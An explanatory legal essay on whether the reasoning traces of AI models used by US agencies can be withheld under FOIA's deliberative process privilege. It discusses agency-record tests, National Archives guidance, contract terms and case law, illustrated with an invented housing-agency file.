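# Should the reasoning traces of government AI systems be shielded as deliberative material?

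## What reasoning traces are and what the deliberative process privilege protects

In 2026 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) withheld more than 100 documents about its use of AI to identify regulations to change or eliminate. According to Lauren Harper of the Freedom of the Press Foundation, who criticized the move, HUD claimed that the deliberative process privilege covered AI prompts and "deliberative AI input."

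The deliberative process privilege is a rule of US law that lets the government withhold records of the advice and debate that precede a decision. It developed around deliberation among people, such as when a junior official writes a memo, a senior one objects in the margin and a lawyer redrafts it. Agencies now also consult AI models on such decisions, and many of these models generate pages of intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. A trace can look much like the official's memo, with options, objections and a final recommendation. Whether the law should shield it for the same reasons depends on what a trace is and what the privilege is for.

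The AI systems in question do fairly ordinary government work. According to FedScoop's *HUD eyes AI tool to review grant spending. Housing advocates have concerns* (2026), HUD planned to start using an AI tool at the end of September 2026 to analyze every check that a grant recipient writes. An earlier HUD tool, SweetREX, made recommendations about housing rules, and FedScoop found internal documents that presented elimination to legal and policy staff as "the default case".

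### How a model produces a reasoning trace

A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes how probable every possible next token is, given all the text so far, then picks one and adds it to the text. That text includes the prompt, meaning the instructions and material that a person or program supplied, and whatever the model has already generated. So if the model generates a page of working before its answer, the answer depends on that page as well as on the prompt. Generating the working first often improves answers to hard problems.

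People first got this effect by asking models to write out their steps. *To Redact, or not to Redact?* (Larooij and Graus, 2026) used this kind of prompt to test whether models can identify the sentences in government papers that the deliberative process privilege would cover. The test used 4,502 sentences from the Clinton White House. When simply asked the question, a small model, Qwen3.5 9B, found 46% of the deliberative sentences. When the prompt made it first state whether the sentence concerned an open decision, and then whether it gave an opinion or a fact, it found 75%, but the share of its flags that were right fell from 71% to 54%. The longer prompt also explained the legal terms, so the changes can't be attributed to the written steps alone. With a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same change in prompt made both figures slightly worse.

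A reasoning model generates such steps without being asked because its developer (the company that builds it) has trained it to. The developer gives the model many problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or coding problems. The model generates working and an answer for each, and training adjusts it to make the kinds of working that led to right answers more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning. The score usually depends on the answer rather than the working, so a trace is text that has proved useful for reaching answers, not an explanation written for a reader. Experiments are needed to determine how far a trace states what actually produced the answer (its faithfulness).

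When the model finishes its reasoning, it generates a marker and then the answer. Software around the model uses the marker to separate the reasoning from the answer.

### What one exchange leaves behind

One question to a reasoning model can produce half a dozen kinds of text, and it matters which kind a legal argument is about.

The prompt often contains more than the official typed, since the software may add standing instructions from the agency or the developer. Many systems also search a database before the model runs and paste the passages they find into the prompt. These passages come from documents that existed before anyone consulted the model, which might be statistics, letters from the public or old memos.

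The raw trace is the intermediate text exactly as the model generated it. Users often do not see it. Some developers instead show a summarized trace, which a second model usually writes and which can leave out dead ends, doubts and repeated checks. An agency that buys a commercial service may therefore have only the summary, while one that runs a downloadable model on its own machines can keep the full raw trace.

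The output is the answer the model returns, such as a classification, a recommendation, or a page of prose. It becomes a draft when someone in the agency uses it, usually with changes, as a working version of an agency document. HUD's definition of outputs is wider and includes "any other form of processed information produced by the AI model", which seems to cover the trace too. The narrower definition is more useful here because an official who reads and forwards an answer may never have opened its trace.

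Even so, the line between trace and output depends partly on the software's setup. Larooij and Graus required their models to return the reasoning steps and the verdict in one structured answer, so the reasoning was part of the output. A reasoning model might put much the same sentences in a trace that nobody at the agency sees.

### How a FOIA request runs

The public can request this material under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). According to Barczewski's (2024) overview for Congress, *The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)*, Congress passed the act in 1966 because agencies had been using vague exceptions in an older law to withhold almost anything, and because that law gave requesters no way to challenge a refusal in court.

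Anyone can file a FOIA request. It has to describe the records well enough that an employee who knows the subject could find them with reasonable effort. The agency must then search, and it has twenty working days, or thirty in unusual circumstances, to tell the requester whether it will comply. By then it must at least indicate what it will release and which exemptions it will claim for the rest, though it can hand over the records later. FOIA has nine exemptions, ranging from classified information to geological data about wells. They allow an agency to withhold records but don't require it to, so an agency that could lawfully withhold a trace can generally still publish it.

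A requester who is refused normally appeals within the agency before suing in federal district court, but can go straight to court if the agency misses its deadline. On paper, the requester has the advantage in court, because the judge decides the matter afresh and the statute, in GovInfo's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, puts the burden "on the agency to sustain its action".

The requester is at a disadvantage because only the agency has seen the records. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, tried to reduce that disadvantage in *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973). Agencies now commonly defend a withholding with a "Vaughn index", a list that describes the withheld records and ties each claimed exemption to the part of the record it covers.

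Such a list can still reveal very little. On October 30, 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director gave one to the Protect Democracy Project, which had sued for records on a voluntary scheme for reviewing AI models before release. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the government withheld all 30 records, which came to 60 pages. For what looks like the central document, the list gives the title ("Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models"), the date, the length (seven pages) and the numbers of three exemptions.

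Courts sometimes reject thin descriptions. In its FOIA guide, the Department of Justice treats the quality of the index and the agency's accompanying declaration as crucial, and it lists cases that agencies lost or had to argue again because they had told the court too little. An index entry that read "AI reasoning, 14 pages, Exemption 5" would risk the same outcome.

If a judge can't decide from the agency's descriptions, the judge may read the withheld records in private, or *in camera*. Judges generally reserve this for exceptional cases. It suits disputes that involve few documents and depend on their contents, so it could work well for a dispute over one or two traces.

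### The text of Exemption 5 and the two-part test

Exemption 5, the one that concerns deliberation, covers "inter-agency or intra-agency memorandums or letters", but only those that a private party suing the agency would have no legal right to obtain. The Department of Justice calls this language "somewhat opaque", but the courts have settled how to read it. The record must count as a communication within or between agencies, and the agency must normally be able to withhold it in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side gives the other its relevant documents. The exemption therefore includes the privileges that the government has in ordinary litigation, such as attorney-client privilege. Agencies invoke the deliberative process privilege most often.

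In an ordinary lawsuit, a party can overcome the deliberative process privilege by showing a strong enough need for the document. That argument isn't available under FOIA, because the Supreme Court's test is whether litigants would get the document routinely, and a document that requires a special showing of need is not routinely available. Someone who lost a grant after an AI review therefore has no better claim under FOIA than anyone else. The only fixed limit is that the privilege does not apply to records that were already 25 years old when requested.

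To use the privilege, the agency has to prove that the record is both predecisional and deliberative. Courts define a predecisional record as one "antecedent to the adoption of an agency policy". A deliberative record, as the D.C. Circuit explained in 1975, is one that "makes recommendations or expresses opinions on legal or policy matters". A letter explaining last year's decision isn't predecisional, even if it is full of opinion. If an agency compiled a table of rents before deciding, the table is predecisional but not deliberative, because it makes no recommendation.

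Two sentences that Larooij and Graus paraphrase from the White House papers illustrate the second half of the test. One suggests announcing a new child-care corps within AmeriCorps, the national service program. The other reports that up to 20,000 prisoners may be receiving benefits improperly. The annotators marked only the first as deliberative.

An agency may withhold material that passes both halves of the test only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, and it must release any other parts of the record that it can reasonably separate.

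### Why courts recognize the privilege

Judges justify the privilege by saying it protects the quality of decisions. They give three reasons for this, and some apply to AI material better than others.

The best-known purpose of the privilege is to protect candor. Agency witnesses told Congress in the 1960s that staff would not give frank advice if they had to "operate in a fishbowl", and the House committee that reported the Freedom of Information Act bill accepted the point. An analyst who thinks her boss's favorite proposal is a mistake will say so more readily in a memo that stays inside the agency. An employee can make the same kind of remark in a prompt, but a trace contains employees' remarks only when it repeats them from the prompt, as it may.

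Courts also want to keep proposals from being disclosed before the agency adopts them. In *Wolfe v. HHS* (1988), the D.C. Circuit let the health department withhold records that showed which actions the Food and Drug Administration had completed and which were still waiting for approval higher up. The court reasoned that disclosure would force officials to "punch a public time clock" and could lead to hasty decisions. This concern applies whether an analyst or a model wrote a draft notice, because the draft reveals the agency's plan either way. The concern mostly disappears once the agency has announced its decision, although the privilege itself survives the announcement.

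The remaining reason is to avoid public confusion. If staff floated five arguments for a policy and the official relied on one, people who read the staff memo may mistake the other four for the government's grounds. This seems at first to be the most natural argument for shielding traces, since a model typically generates several lines of argument and abandons some of them. But the Supreme Court limited the argument in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), where it recognized that the public has a vital interest in "the reasons which did supply the basis" for a policy that the agency actually adopted. If an official signs what a model recommended and adds no reasons of her own, the model's text may be the closest thing to a statement of grounds, and withholding it could cause more confusion than releasing it.

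### An invented file

Take an imaginary housing agency with a rule that makes landlords in a subsidy program inspect their heating systems every year. An analyst in the policy office asks a reasoning model whether to rescind the rule. Under its contract with the developer, the agency receives the raw trace as well as the summary. Six weeks later the agency rescinds the rule, and a tenants' group files a FOIA request for everything on the decision. The file looks like this:

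| Item | Where it came from | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The analyst | A request to weigh costs, benefits and legal risk and to draft a memo, with a remark that the agency's leadership wants the rule gone |
| Documents supplied | The analyst and a search tool | The text of the rule, a table of inspection costs, five years of tenants' complaints about heating |
| Raw trace | The model | Eleven pages: a sum of the costs, a note that complaints fell by a third under the rule, a passage in favor of inspections every three years, a reference to what the leadership wants, and a conclusion for rescission |
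| Summarized trace | A second model at the developer | Half a page on costs and the conclusion, with nothing on the three-year option or the leadership |
| Draft memo | The model's output, in which the analyst rewrote two paragraphs | A recommendation to rescind the rule because of its cost |
| Signed decision | An assistant secretary | The rescission, on grounds of cost and of overlap with state inspection laws, a point absent from the trace |

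The tenants' group should get the signed decision without a dispute, because it is the agency's final position. The other five items predate the signature, so the agency can at least argue for withholding them. Their contents differ, though. The cost table contains no opinions, while the prompt includes an official's unguarded remark. The raw trace is eleven pages that no employee wrote, and it mixes arithmetic with a compromise that nobody took up and an echo of the official's remark.

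## When a reasoning trace counts as a government record

HUD treated its AI prompts as records covered by FOIA when it claimed a privilege over them. But an agency can first argue that such text isn't an agency record. If a court agrees, the agency can withhold the text without an exemption, and the court doesn't have to decide whether it was advice or fact.

### What makes something an agency record

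FOIA gives the public a right to "agency records" without defining them. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *United States Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989), material is an agency record if the agency created or obtained it and controls it when the request arrives. A tax publisher had asked the Justice Department for copies of court decisions that its lawyers received in tax cases. The department objected that FOIA doesn't cover the courts that wrote them. The Court rejected this argument because agencies routinely use material that outsiders produce, and Congress wanted the public to have access to it. So an agency can't avoid FOIA just by arguing that a company's model wrote the trace. If the trace reached the agency's computers in the course of official work, the agency obtained it. The agency also has the burden of proving that a trace is not an agency record.

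Two Supreme Court decisions from 1980 limit what counts as an agency record. In *Kissinger v. Reporters Committee*, Henry Kissinger had moved notes of his White House telephone calls to his office at the State Department. The Court held that their location didn't make them State Department records, since the department had never produced, filed or used them. In *Forsham v. Harris*, federal grants had paid for a medical study, and the agencies had a right to see the raw data but never collected it. The Court held that a right of access didn't make the data agency records.

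The D.C. Circuit considers four factors when deciding whether an agency controls a document: whether its creator meant to keep or give up control, whether the agency can use and dispose of it freely, how much staff have read or relied on it, and how far it has become part of the agency's files. Staff use often decides the case. Barczewski describes a dispute over electronic calendars at the Department of Agriculture. The calendars that officials distributed to other staff were agency records, but one that an official shared only with his secretaries was not.

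The closest precedent for a trace that nobody opened is *Cause of Action Institute v. Office of Management and Budget* (2021). A nonprofit had requested about six months of browsing histories from four senior officials at the Office of Management and Budget and the Department of Agriculture. Judge Rao, writing for the D.C. Circuit, held that the histories weren't agency records. Employees could delete most of them at will, and browser settings erased the rest within a few months. Most importantly, the agencies had never used the histories. It made no difference that other staff could have accessed them. In a footnote, Rao also doubted that the agencies had "created" the histories, since the browser generates them automatically.

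### Federal records and the National Archives guidance

The term "federal record" comes from the Federal Records Act, which governs what agencies must keep and when they may destroy it. FOIA, which governs access to whatever agencies have, uses a different term. Under the Federal Records Act, a document is a federal record if the agency made or received it in the course of public business and preserved it, or should have, as evidence of the agency's activities or for the information in it.

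The records statute and FOIA cover overlapping but different sets of records. When the Supreme Court drew on the records statute in 1989, it quoted the words "made or received" but not the condition about preservation that follows them. A trace that an agency had no duty to keep could therefore be an agency record under FOIA, if it's on the agency's server when the request arrives and the agency controls it. But FOIA doesn't oblige agencies to create or retain anything, so a requester can't use it to obtain a trace that the agency has deleted, even if the records statute required the agency to keep it.

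The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* applies the second definition to AI. The memorandum is undated, but Fischer (2026), the government's acting chief records officer, issued it under a cover memo of the same title dated August 21, 2026. It affects AI users across government, who numbered more than 3.4 million in May, according to an official cited in FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*.

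Under the guidance, using an AI platform doesn't in itself create a federal record. Each agency decides whether the text is a record by considering whether it used the text in official business, relied on it in a decision, circulated it, integrated it into its systems, controlled it, or has a business or legal need to retain it. Saved prompts that employees circulate and saved outputs that the agency uses would likely be records, while research results that nobody acts on likely would not.

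The National Archives illustrates this with two scenarios. In one, an employee asks an AI system preliminary questions for a white paper, with the "audit trail" switched on to log her queries and the results in case she wants to look back. Her assignment then changes, and she never uses, shares or files any of it. The logged queries and results are likely non-records, and the agency can delete them without following a retention schedule. In the other scenario, an agency logs everything its employees do on its AI platform. Its security staff suspect one employee of misusing resources, so they pull that person's log and use it in an investigation. The log becomes a federal record only at that point, even though the AI system had already stored it.

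Neither scenario covers the most common case, in which an official asks an AI system a question, uses the answer in a decision and closes the window. The answer is probably a record, because the agency relied on it. But the guidance doesn't mention reasoning traces, and it's unclear whether relying on an answer counts as relying on the trace behind it.

Agencies may destroy some federal records soon after creating them. An "intermediary" record is one used to create a later record, and the agency may destroy it as soon as the later one exists. A "transitory" record is one the agency needs for less than 180 days and doesn't need to meet financial or legal obligations, and the agency may destroy it when it's no longer needed. A trace that leads to a draft memo looks like a clear example of an intermediary record. But the same guidance requires agencies' policies on AI material to document how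 the agencies form basic policies and to make scrutiny by Congress possible. Deleting the trace as soon as the memo is finished is hard to reconcile with those aims if the trace contains the only evidence that a person or the AI system considered an alternative.

Australia presumes the opposite. Under the National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies*, AI-generated content that agencies create or receive counts as a Commonwealth record from the outset, and agencies must manage it as one.

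### What happens to the housing agency's trace

Whether the tenants' group can request the eleven-page raw trace from the imaginary housing agency depends largely on what happened to the trace after the model generated it.

If the analyst read the draft memo but left the trace unopened in the agency's log, the National Archives would probably class the trace as a non-record, which the agency could delete at any time. If the trace still exists when the request arrives, the agency will cite the browsing-history case, because here too software generated the text automatically and no employee read it.

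The comparison is imperfect because a browsing history only records what an official has already done, whereas the draft memo depended on the trace. The D.C. Circuit's factor covers documents that staff have "read or relied upon", so the tenants' group could argue that the analyst relied on the trace without reading it. That may be a stretch, since a page she never read can't have persuaded her of anything. The agency's settings may give the group a better argument. If the agency stores every trace centrally for three years and stops employees from deleting them, it has exercised the kind of control that the two agencies in the browser case had not. A court would then have to weigh strong evidence of control against the fact that nobody read the trace, and Rao's opinion suggests that this fact would count for a lot.

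If the analyst instead saves the trace to the rulemaking file and her colleagues consult it, there is little doubt that it is an agency record under FOIA, because the agency obtained, filed and used it. It is very likely a federal record too. The trace stays in the permanent file if the agency's filing rules put it there. But if the agency treats it as an intermediary record, staff could lawfully destroy it once the memo exists, weeks before the tenants' group makes its request. The option of inspecting every three years would then be lost, because it appears only in the raw trace.

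A trace that never left the developer's servers is the hardest for the public to obtain. Under the National Archives guidance, an agency hasn't necessarily "received" text that a platform such as ChatGPT or Claude "passively" retains unless someone downloads or captures it and uses it for official purposes. *Forsham* leads to much the same result under FOIA.

A requester could still argue that a trace held by the developer is an agency record. FOIA's definition of a record includes information that a contractor maintains for an agency "for the purposes of records management", although a developer might store traces for its own reasons, such as fixing faults. The D.C. Circuit has also treated data held by a third party as agency records because the agency had "constructive control", meaning the power to direct what happened to the data. But as Barczewski notes, a federal court in New York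 declined to apply that theory in 2009. In 2016 the D.C. Circuit held that an official's work emails don't stop being agency records just because they are in a private account. That ruling concerned an agency head who controlled the account, so it helps a requester less when the official can't access the trace.

### Who keeps the logs under the contract

If constructive control is the test, the contract between agency and developer becomes important evidence. An early example is the amendment to OpenAI's terms of service that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) posted on its website. Under the amendment, "Agency and user-generated content" may be federal records "as determined by the agency", the agency is responsible for managing them, and OpenAI will work with it in good faith so that the company's storage meets the legal requirements. FedScoop's *Generative AI could raise questions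 for federal records laws* described the amendment more strongly in April 2024, as establishing that the model's outputs are federal records.

Enid Zhou of the Electronic Privacy Information Center pointed out to FedScoop that the clause doesn't make clear whether it covers prompts, outputs or both. It is even less clear whether the clause covers a trace, because neither the agency nor the user generated it. Zhou also worried that FOIA officers might be unable or unwilling to search a company's storage. If they didn't search it, even a good records clause would do little to help a requester.

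The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for the whole government, has proposed more specific terms. The first public draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the government ownership of prompts, generated content and logs. A system that used intermediate reasoning would have to summarize its steps and make the summary available to the agency. Contractors would have to provide tools for exporting conversation histories. At the end of the contract, they would have to delete the government's data and certify the deletion, unless the government directed otherwise in writing.

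On June 17, GSA released a revised draft for comment in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the draft defines government data to include all content that the model generates in performing the contract. On its face, that includes the raw trace. But contractors wouldn't have to disclose trade secrets, according to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). A developer that hides its raw traces from customers might well claim they are trade secrets. The contractor's audit logs would also have to track processing without capturing the government's data, so the log could show that the analyst ran a query at 3:10 p.m. but contain none of the eleven pages.

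Contractors doubt they could deliver even the summaries. In *GSA AI Terms and Conditions Comments* (2026), the contractors' group CGP objected that most of its members only integrate or use other companies' models and can't force a developer to disclose intermediate steps at the level the clause requires.

Ownership would help a requester show that the agency can use and dispose of a trace as it likes, which is one of the D.C. Circuit's four factors, but it wouldn't settle whether the trace is an agency record. Rao relied on an earlier case in which the court held that documents the Federal Housing Finance Agency was free to consult, but never had, weren't agency records. An agency that owns traces on a developer's servers but never retrieves any would be in a similar position. The deletion clause also sets a deadline. When the contract ends, the agency loses any traces it hasn't exported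 unless it tells the developer to keep them.

### Whether a model's text is "intra-agency"

Even when a trace is an agency record, the agency can use the deliberative process privilege only if the trace is "inter-agency or intra-agency", as Exemption 5 requires. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users Protective Association* (2001), the Supreme Court stressed that this is a separate condition. An association of irrigators had asked for documents that passed between the Bureau of Indian Affairs and Indian tribes while the government was deciding how to allocate water from the Klamath River basin. The department argued that its consultations with the tribes needed to be frank. The Court unanimously ordered release because the source of a document must be a government agency, and the tribes were outsiders pressing their own competing claims to the water.

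The department relied on lower-court cases about consultants. Those courts had treated property appraisals and draft reports by hired experts as "intra-agency" because the experts did the same job in the agency's deliberations as its own staff would have. The Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that those cases were right, and explained why the tribes were different. A typical consultant represents no interest of its own or of another client, and owes the agency only honesty and its best judgment.

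Some courts had gone further. The Department of Justice's *Freedom of Information Act Guide* (2004) describes *Formaldehyde Institute v. HHS* (1989), in which the D.C. Circuit protected comments by a scientific journal's reviewers on a government scientist's article. The reviewers had no formal relationship with the agency, but the court protected their comments because of the role they played in the agency's decisions. The department also reads *Klamath* narrowly, so that outsiders lose protection only if they seek a benefit at someone else's expense. It argues that two district courts were wrong to deny protection without requiring this condition. The department defends agencies in these lawsuits, so its reading partly reflects its interests as a litigant.

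An agency has two ways to fit a trace into these rules. The simpler is to treat the model as office equipment. An official who writes a memo in a word processor is still its author, and according to the Justice Department's guide, even a policymaker's notes to herself may be protected. On this view, no outsider's interests are involved. But the agency would then have trouble arguing in the same case that the trace isn't its record because software created it.

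The alternative is to treat the model, or the company behind it, as a consultant. The agency pays for its services and asks for its assessment, and the developer presumably has no stake in how often landlords inspect their boilers. GSA's draft terms would also require the model to be truthful and nonpartisan, which is similar to how the Supreme Court described a consultant.

The case against shielding these traces starts with the statute's wording. A commercial model is not a government agency, and the consultant cases involve people whom agencies sought out for their judgment. In a 1988 dissent that *Klamath* quotes, Justice Scalia wrote that an outsider's memo might qualify if it came from "a person acting in a governmentally conferred capacity". A model isn't a person, though its developer is one in the legal sense. But the developer sells access to software and normally doesn't know what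 the analyst asked, so it is hard to say that it advised her. Since the Supreme Court reads FOIA's exemptions narrowly, a judge could reasonably reject the exemption on that basis.

The agency probably has the better argument for everyday policy questions. The danger in *Klamath* was that a competing party could lobby the government in secret, and nobody is lobbying in the heating-inspection file. The agency's position is much weaker when the model's developer has a stake in the decision. If an official asks a model to compare bids for an AI contract and its developer is one of the bidders, the trace comes from a model which that bidder trained and may have given standing instructions. The requester would still have to show that the company's interest influenced the trace, which is difficult without seeing it. A judge could read the trace in private before accepting that it came from a disinterested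 adviser.

Some of what goes into a prompt can't pass the threshold, whatever courts decide about the model. The tenants' complaints in the housing agency's file are letters from outsiders who wanted something from the government, and an analyst doesn't turn them into intra-agency memorandums by pasting them into a chat window.

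## When a trace or draft comes before the decision and when it becomes part of it

An agency can withhold text that qualifies as an intra-agency record under the deliberative process privilege only if the text is also predecisional. Everything in the housing agency's file except the signed rescission came before the decision, but timing alone doesn't settle whether the privilege applies, because courts also consider what the agency did with a document.

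### Timing and function

In *United States Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court defined predecisional documents as those "generated before the agency's final decision on the matter". A document expresses a final decision if the agency treats it as its settled view, so that legal consequences follow from it. A memo that leaves officials free to change their minds doesn't express a final decision, even if it is the last document written on the subject.

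The agency doesn't have to point to a decision the document led to. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the Supreme Court observed that agencies constantly review their policies and produce recommendations that never become decisions. But some appeals courts have required agencies to identify a specific decision, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Deliberative Process Privilege*. That requirement could matter a lot for an agency whose staff ask a model about hundreds of rules, since most of the traces will lead to no decision.

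Courts also consider who wrote to whom. A memo from a subordinate to a superior is more likely to be advice, while one from a superior to a subordinate is more likely to contain instructions or explain a decision. An analyst's prompt asking a one-off question is a request for advice, but a prompt telling a model how to treat every case looks more like an order to staff.

### Advice and reasons in *Sears*

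*Sears* concerned the National Labor Relations Board, which can hear an unfair labor practice case only if its General Counsel files a complaint. The retailer Sears asked for memos in which the General Counsel's office told regional directors whether to file. A memo telling a director not to file ended the matter, because nobody could review the refusal.

The Supreme Court ordered the release of the memos that refused a complaint because they were final opinions, which Exemption 5 can never cover. The memos that directed a complaint stayed secret, mainly because they would contain the lawyers' strategy for the coming case.

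Justice White's opinion reasoned from the purpose of the privilege. Advice can affect the quality of a decision only if it reaches the official beforehand. Releasing an explanation written afterwards therefore does little harm, and the public has a stronger interest in reading it. White thought the public was only "marginally concerned" with arguments for a policy that the agency rejected, or with arguments that could have been the basis for its policy but weren't. A trace can easily contain both unused arguments and the actual grounds for a decision. In the heating file, the passage on inspections every three years discusses a rejected option, while the sum of the costs may be the actual ground for the rescission.

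### Drafts that went no further in *Sierra Club*

In 2013 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was working on a rule about structures that draw in water to cool industrial equipment and can trap and kill fish. It had to consult two federal wildlife services on whether the rule would jeopardize endangered species. In December, staff at each service finished a draft opinion concluding that it would and sent the draft to their superiors. The superiors decided that "more work needed to be done", and neither approved the drafts nor sent them to the EPA. The EPA then changed its rule, and the services cleared the new version in 2014, so the drafts turned out to be the last opinions the services wrote on the 2013 version.

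The Court ruled 7–2 that the services could withhold the drafts. Justice Barrett wrote that they came last only because they "died on the vine". The Sierra Club argued that the drafts must have had an effect, since the EPA changed course, but the Court counted only legal effects. The group also said the drafts were polished and needed only an autopen signature. Barrett replied that the decisive fact was the lack of approval, not the level of polish. Her reply applies directly to AI drafts, because a model's first attempt usually looks finished but remains a draft until an official approves it.

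Justice Breyer, in a dissent that Justice Sotomayor joined, agreed that a document's function is what matters but described the process differently. Once a service sends a draft opinion to the EPA, he argued, its findings about wildlife are normally settled, and the remaining talks are about how the EPA can avoid the harm. The EPA has the same choices whether it receives a draft or a final opinion. The Fish and Wildlife Service also issued only two final opinions finding jeopardy in 6,829 formal consultations between 2008 and 2015. Breyer would have sent the case back for a lower court to determine how much work remained on these drafts.

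His objection would be serious if agency staff routinely acted on a model's drafts and seldom produced a formal version. Barrett's majority opinion left room for it, calling the test "functional rather than formal" and saying the privilege fails if an agency hides a functionally final decision in a draft. Harper's *HUD invents an AI FOIA privilege to hide housing policy* reports a possible recent example, in which the FOIA chief at the Department of Homeland Security told officials to keep signed, completed privacy assessments in "draft" status. If that's accurate, the signatures are much better evidence of whether the assessments were final than the "draft" label is.

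SCOTUSblog noted that Barrett barely explained how releasing such drafts would make staff less candid. A requester therefore can't show that a model's draft was final just by arguing that a model has no career to protect, though that argument bears on other parts of the test.

### Adoption and secret law

Under *Sears*, a predecisional memo loses its Exemption 5 protection if the agency expressly adopts it in a final opinion or incorporates it there by reference. Justice White thought this would hardly discourage frank advice, because the agency has to defend the reasoning it adopts, and employees generally like people to know that their suggestions prevailed.

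The D.C. Circuit went further in *Coastal States Gas Corporation v. Department of Energy* (1980), holding that a document also loses its status if the agency adopts it "formally or informally" as its position or uses it in dealing with the public. The case concerned memos in which the department's regional lawyers told auditors how its regulations applied to particular companies. The memos weren't formally binding, but auditors routinely relied on them, and the court ordered their release. It wanted to stop agencies from building up "secret law", rules they apply to people but don't publish.

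In *Tax Analysts v. Internal Revenue Service* (1997), the D.C. Circuit applied this principle to about 1,300 memos in which the Internal Revenue Service's (IRS) chief counsel's office answered legal questions from field staff. A memo might well precede the field office's decision about a taxpayer, but it stated the agency's position on the law, so it didn't precede the agency's decision about that position. The IRS also pointed out that the memos could weigh the strengths and weaknesses of alternative views. The court answered that an opinion about what isn't the law is as much a statement of policy as an opinion about what is. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Significant New Decisions* (1997) called the ruling "troubling" and suggested that it might be limited to its unique facts.

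Both cases involved government lawyers whose views carried weight, whereas a general-purpose model has no official standing. But an agency can give a model much the same role through how it uses the model. Suppose the housing agency had set up a model to answer its inspectors' questions about the heating rule, and the inspectors generally followed the answers. Those answers would serve the same function as the IRS memos. The requester would have an even stronger claim to the standing instructions in the prompt. If the agency has instructed the model to treat a missing certificate as a violation, it has settled that point before any landlord's case comes up.

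HUD's internal documents on SweetREX, which presented elimination of a rule as "the default case", raise a similar issue. If HUD wrote that presumption into the tool's prompts, a requester could argue that it was a policy already in force. HUD could answer that the presumption only shaped recommendations and that an official still had to decide on each rule. That answer is stronger the more often officials rejected the recommendations.

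### An official rewrites the model's draft

In the heating file, the analyst rewrote two paragraphs of the model's memo, and the result went to an assistant secretary who was free to reject it. The model's draft and the analyst's version are both predecisional, and so is the trace the model generated while writing the draft.

The tenants' group could object that the decision came first. The analyst mentioned in the prompt that the leadership wants the rule gone, and courts distinguish documents that help an official reach a decision from documents that support one already made.

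The D.C. Circuit faced a similar argument in *Campaign Legal Center v. DOJ* (2022). In 2017 the Attorney General decided to ask the Census Bureau to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census, and Justice Department staff then drafted the request letter. A trial judge ordered the department to release the drafts because they came after the decision. The appeals court reversed because staff still had to choose which reasons to give and how far to qualify them, and it treated those choices as policy decisions that remained open until the letter was final.

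Under that ruling, the housing agency could probably withhold both the draft and the trace even if its leaders had made up their minds, as long as the analyst was still working out the grounds for the decision. The agency's case would be even easier if its leaders had only a preference.

### An official signs the model's draft unchanged

Now suppose the model drafts the rescission notice itself and the assistant secretary signs it without changing a word. The draft was predecisional when the model produced it, but her signature gave it the approval that was missing in *Sierra Club* and made its text the agency's decision. The agency has no good reason to withhold the earlier copy, because it reveals nothing that the notice doesn't.

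The trace behind the notice remains predecisional unless the agency adopts it too. But the agency would find it harder to show that its staff had exercised any judgment. In the census case, the D.C. Circuit considered it critical that the Justice Department "did not rotely adopt" a draft supplied by a Commerce Department adviser. The adviser's draft was little more than a page long and contained almost no analysis of case law. The final letter was more than three pages long and made more careful claims. An official who signs a model's text unchanged can't point to such differences, although meeting notes or her comments on the draft might show that she considered it properly.

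The agency has a better argument if the assistant secretary signed only an approval of a recommendation. *Renegotiation Board v. Grumman Aircraft*, a companion case to *Sears*, concerned reports that a board used as a basis for discussion when deciding whether contractors had made excess profits. The Supreme Court refused to assume that the reports always stated the final views of at least some board members. Similarly, an assistant secretary who writes "approved" on a model's memo may agree with the result for reasons of her own. That is easy to believe if she gives those reasons somewhere, but less convincing if the memo contains the only reasons in the file.

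### A system decides benefit claims with no human step

If a system denies a benefit claim and sends the letter without anyone reviewing it, the output that denies the claim is the decision, so it isn't predecisional. The closest authority is *Sears*, where the memos refusing a complaint finally disposed of a private party's case. A right to appeal to a human official doesn't make the denial tentative, because Justice White compared such a memo to a trial court's order, which takes effect even though a higher court might overturn it.

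The trace is harder to classify. The model generated it a few seconds before the denial, so it meets the literal definition of "predecisional," which favors the agency. The claimant can respond that the privilege protects advice to a decisionmaker, and no decisionmaker received the trace.

The agency could respond that the system took the decisionmaker's place. The trace would then resemble the drafts of an administrative law judge, an official who decides cases within an agency. The D.C. Circuit has said that such a judge's drafting generally remains predecisional even after the judge knows how the case will come out.

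This is a reasonable comparison, except that the judge eventually issues an opinion. If the claimant's letter contains only the word "ineligible", the trace may be the only account of why. FOIA doesn't require the agency to write a better one, since the Supreme Court in *Sears* refused to make the labor board create explanations it hadn't written. But if the agency keeps traces as its record of why it denied claims, and its appeals staff consult them to learn the reasons, it is using them as its explanations. The claimant should then win on this point, though other exemptions might protect personal details about other people.

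Adding a nominal reviewer wouldn't necessarily change the result. The Reporters Committee explains that courts look past formal lines of authority to how an agency actually makes its decisions. The system's output is a recommendation if a caseworker examines each claim and often disagrees with the system, but a court could treat that output as the decision if she confirms every denial within seconds.

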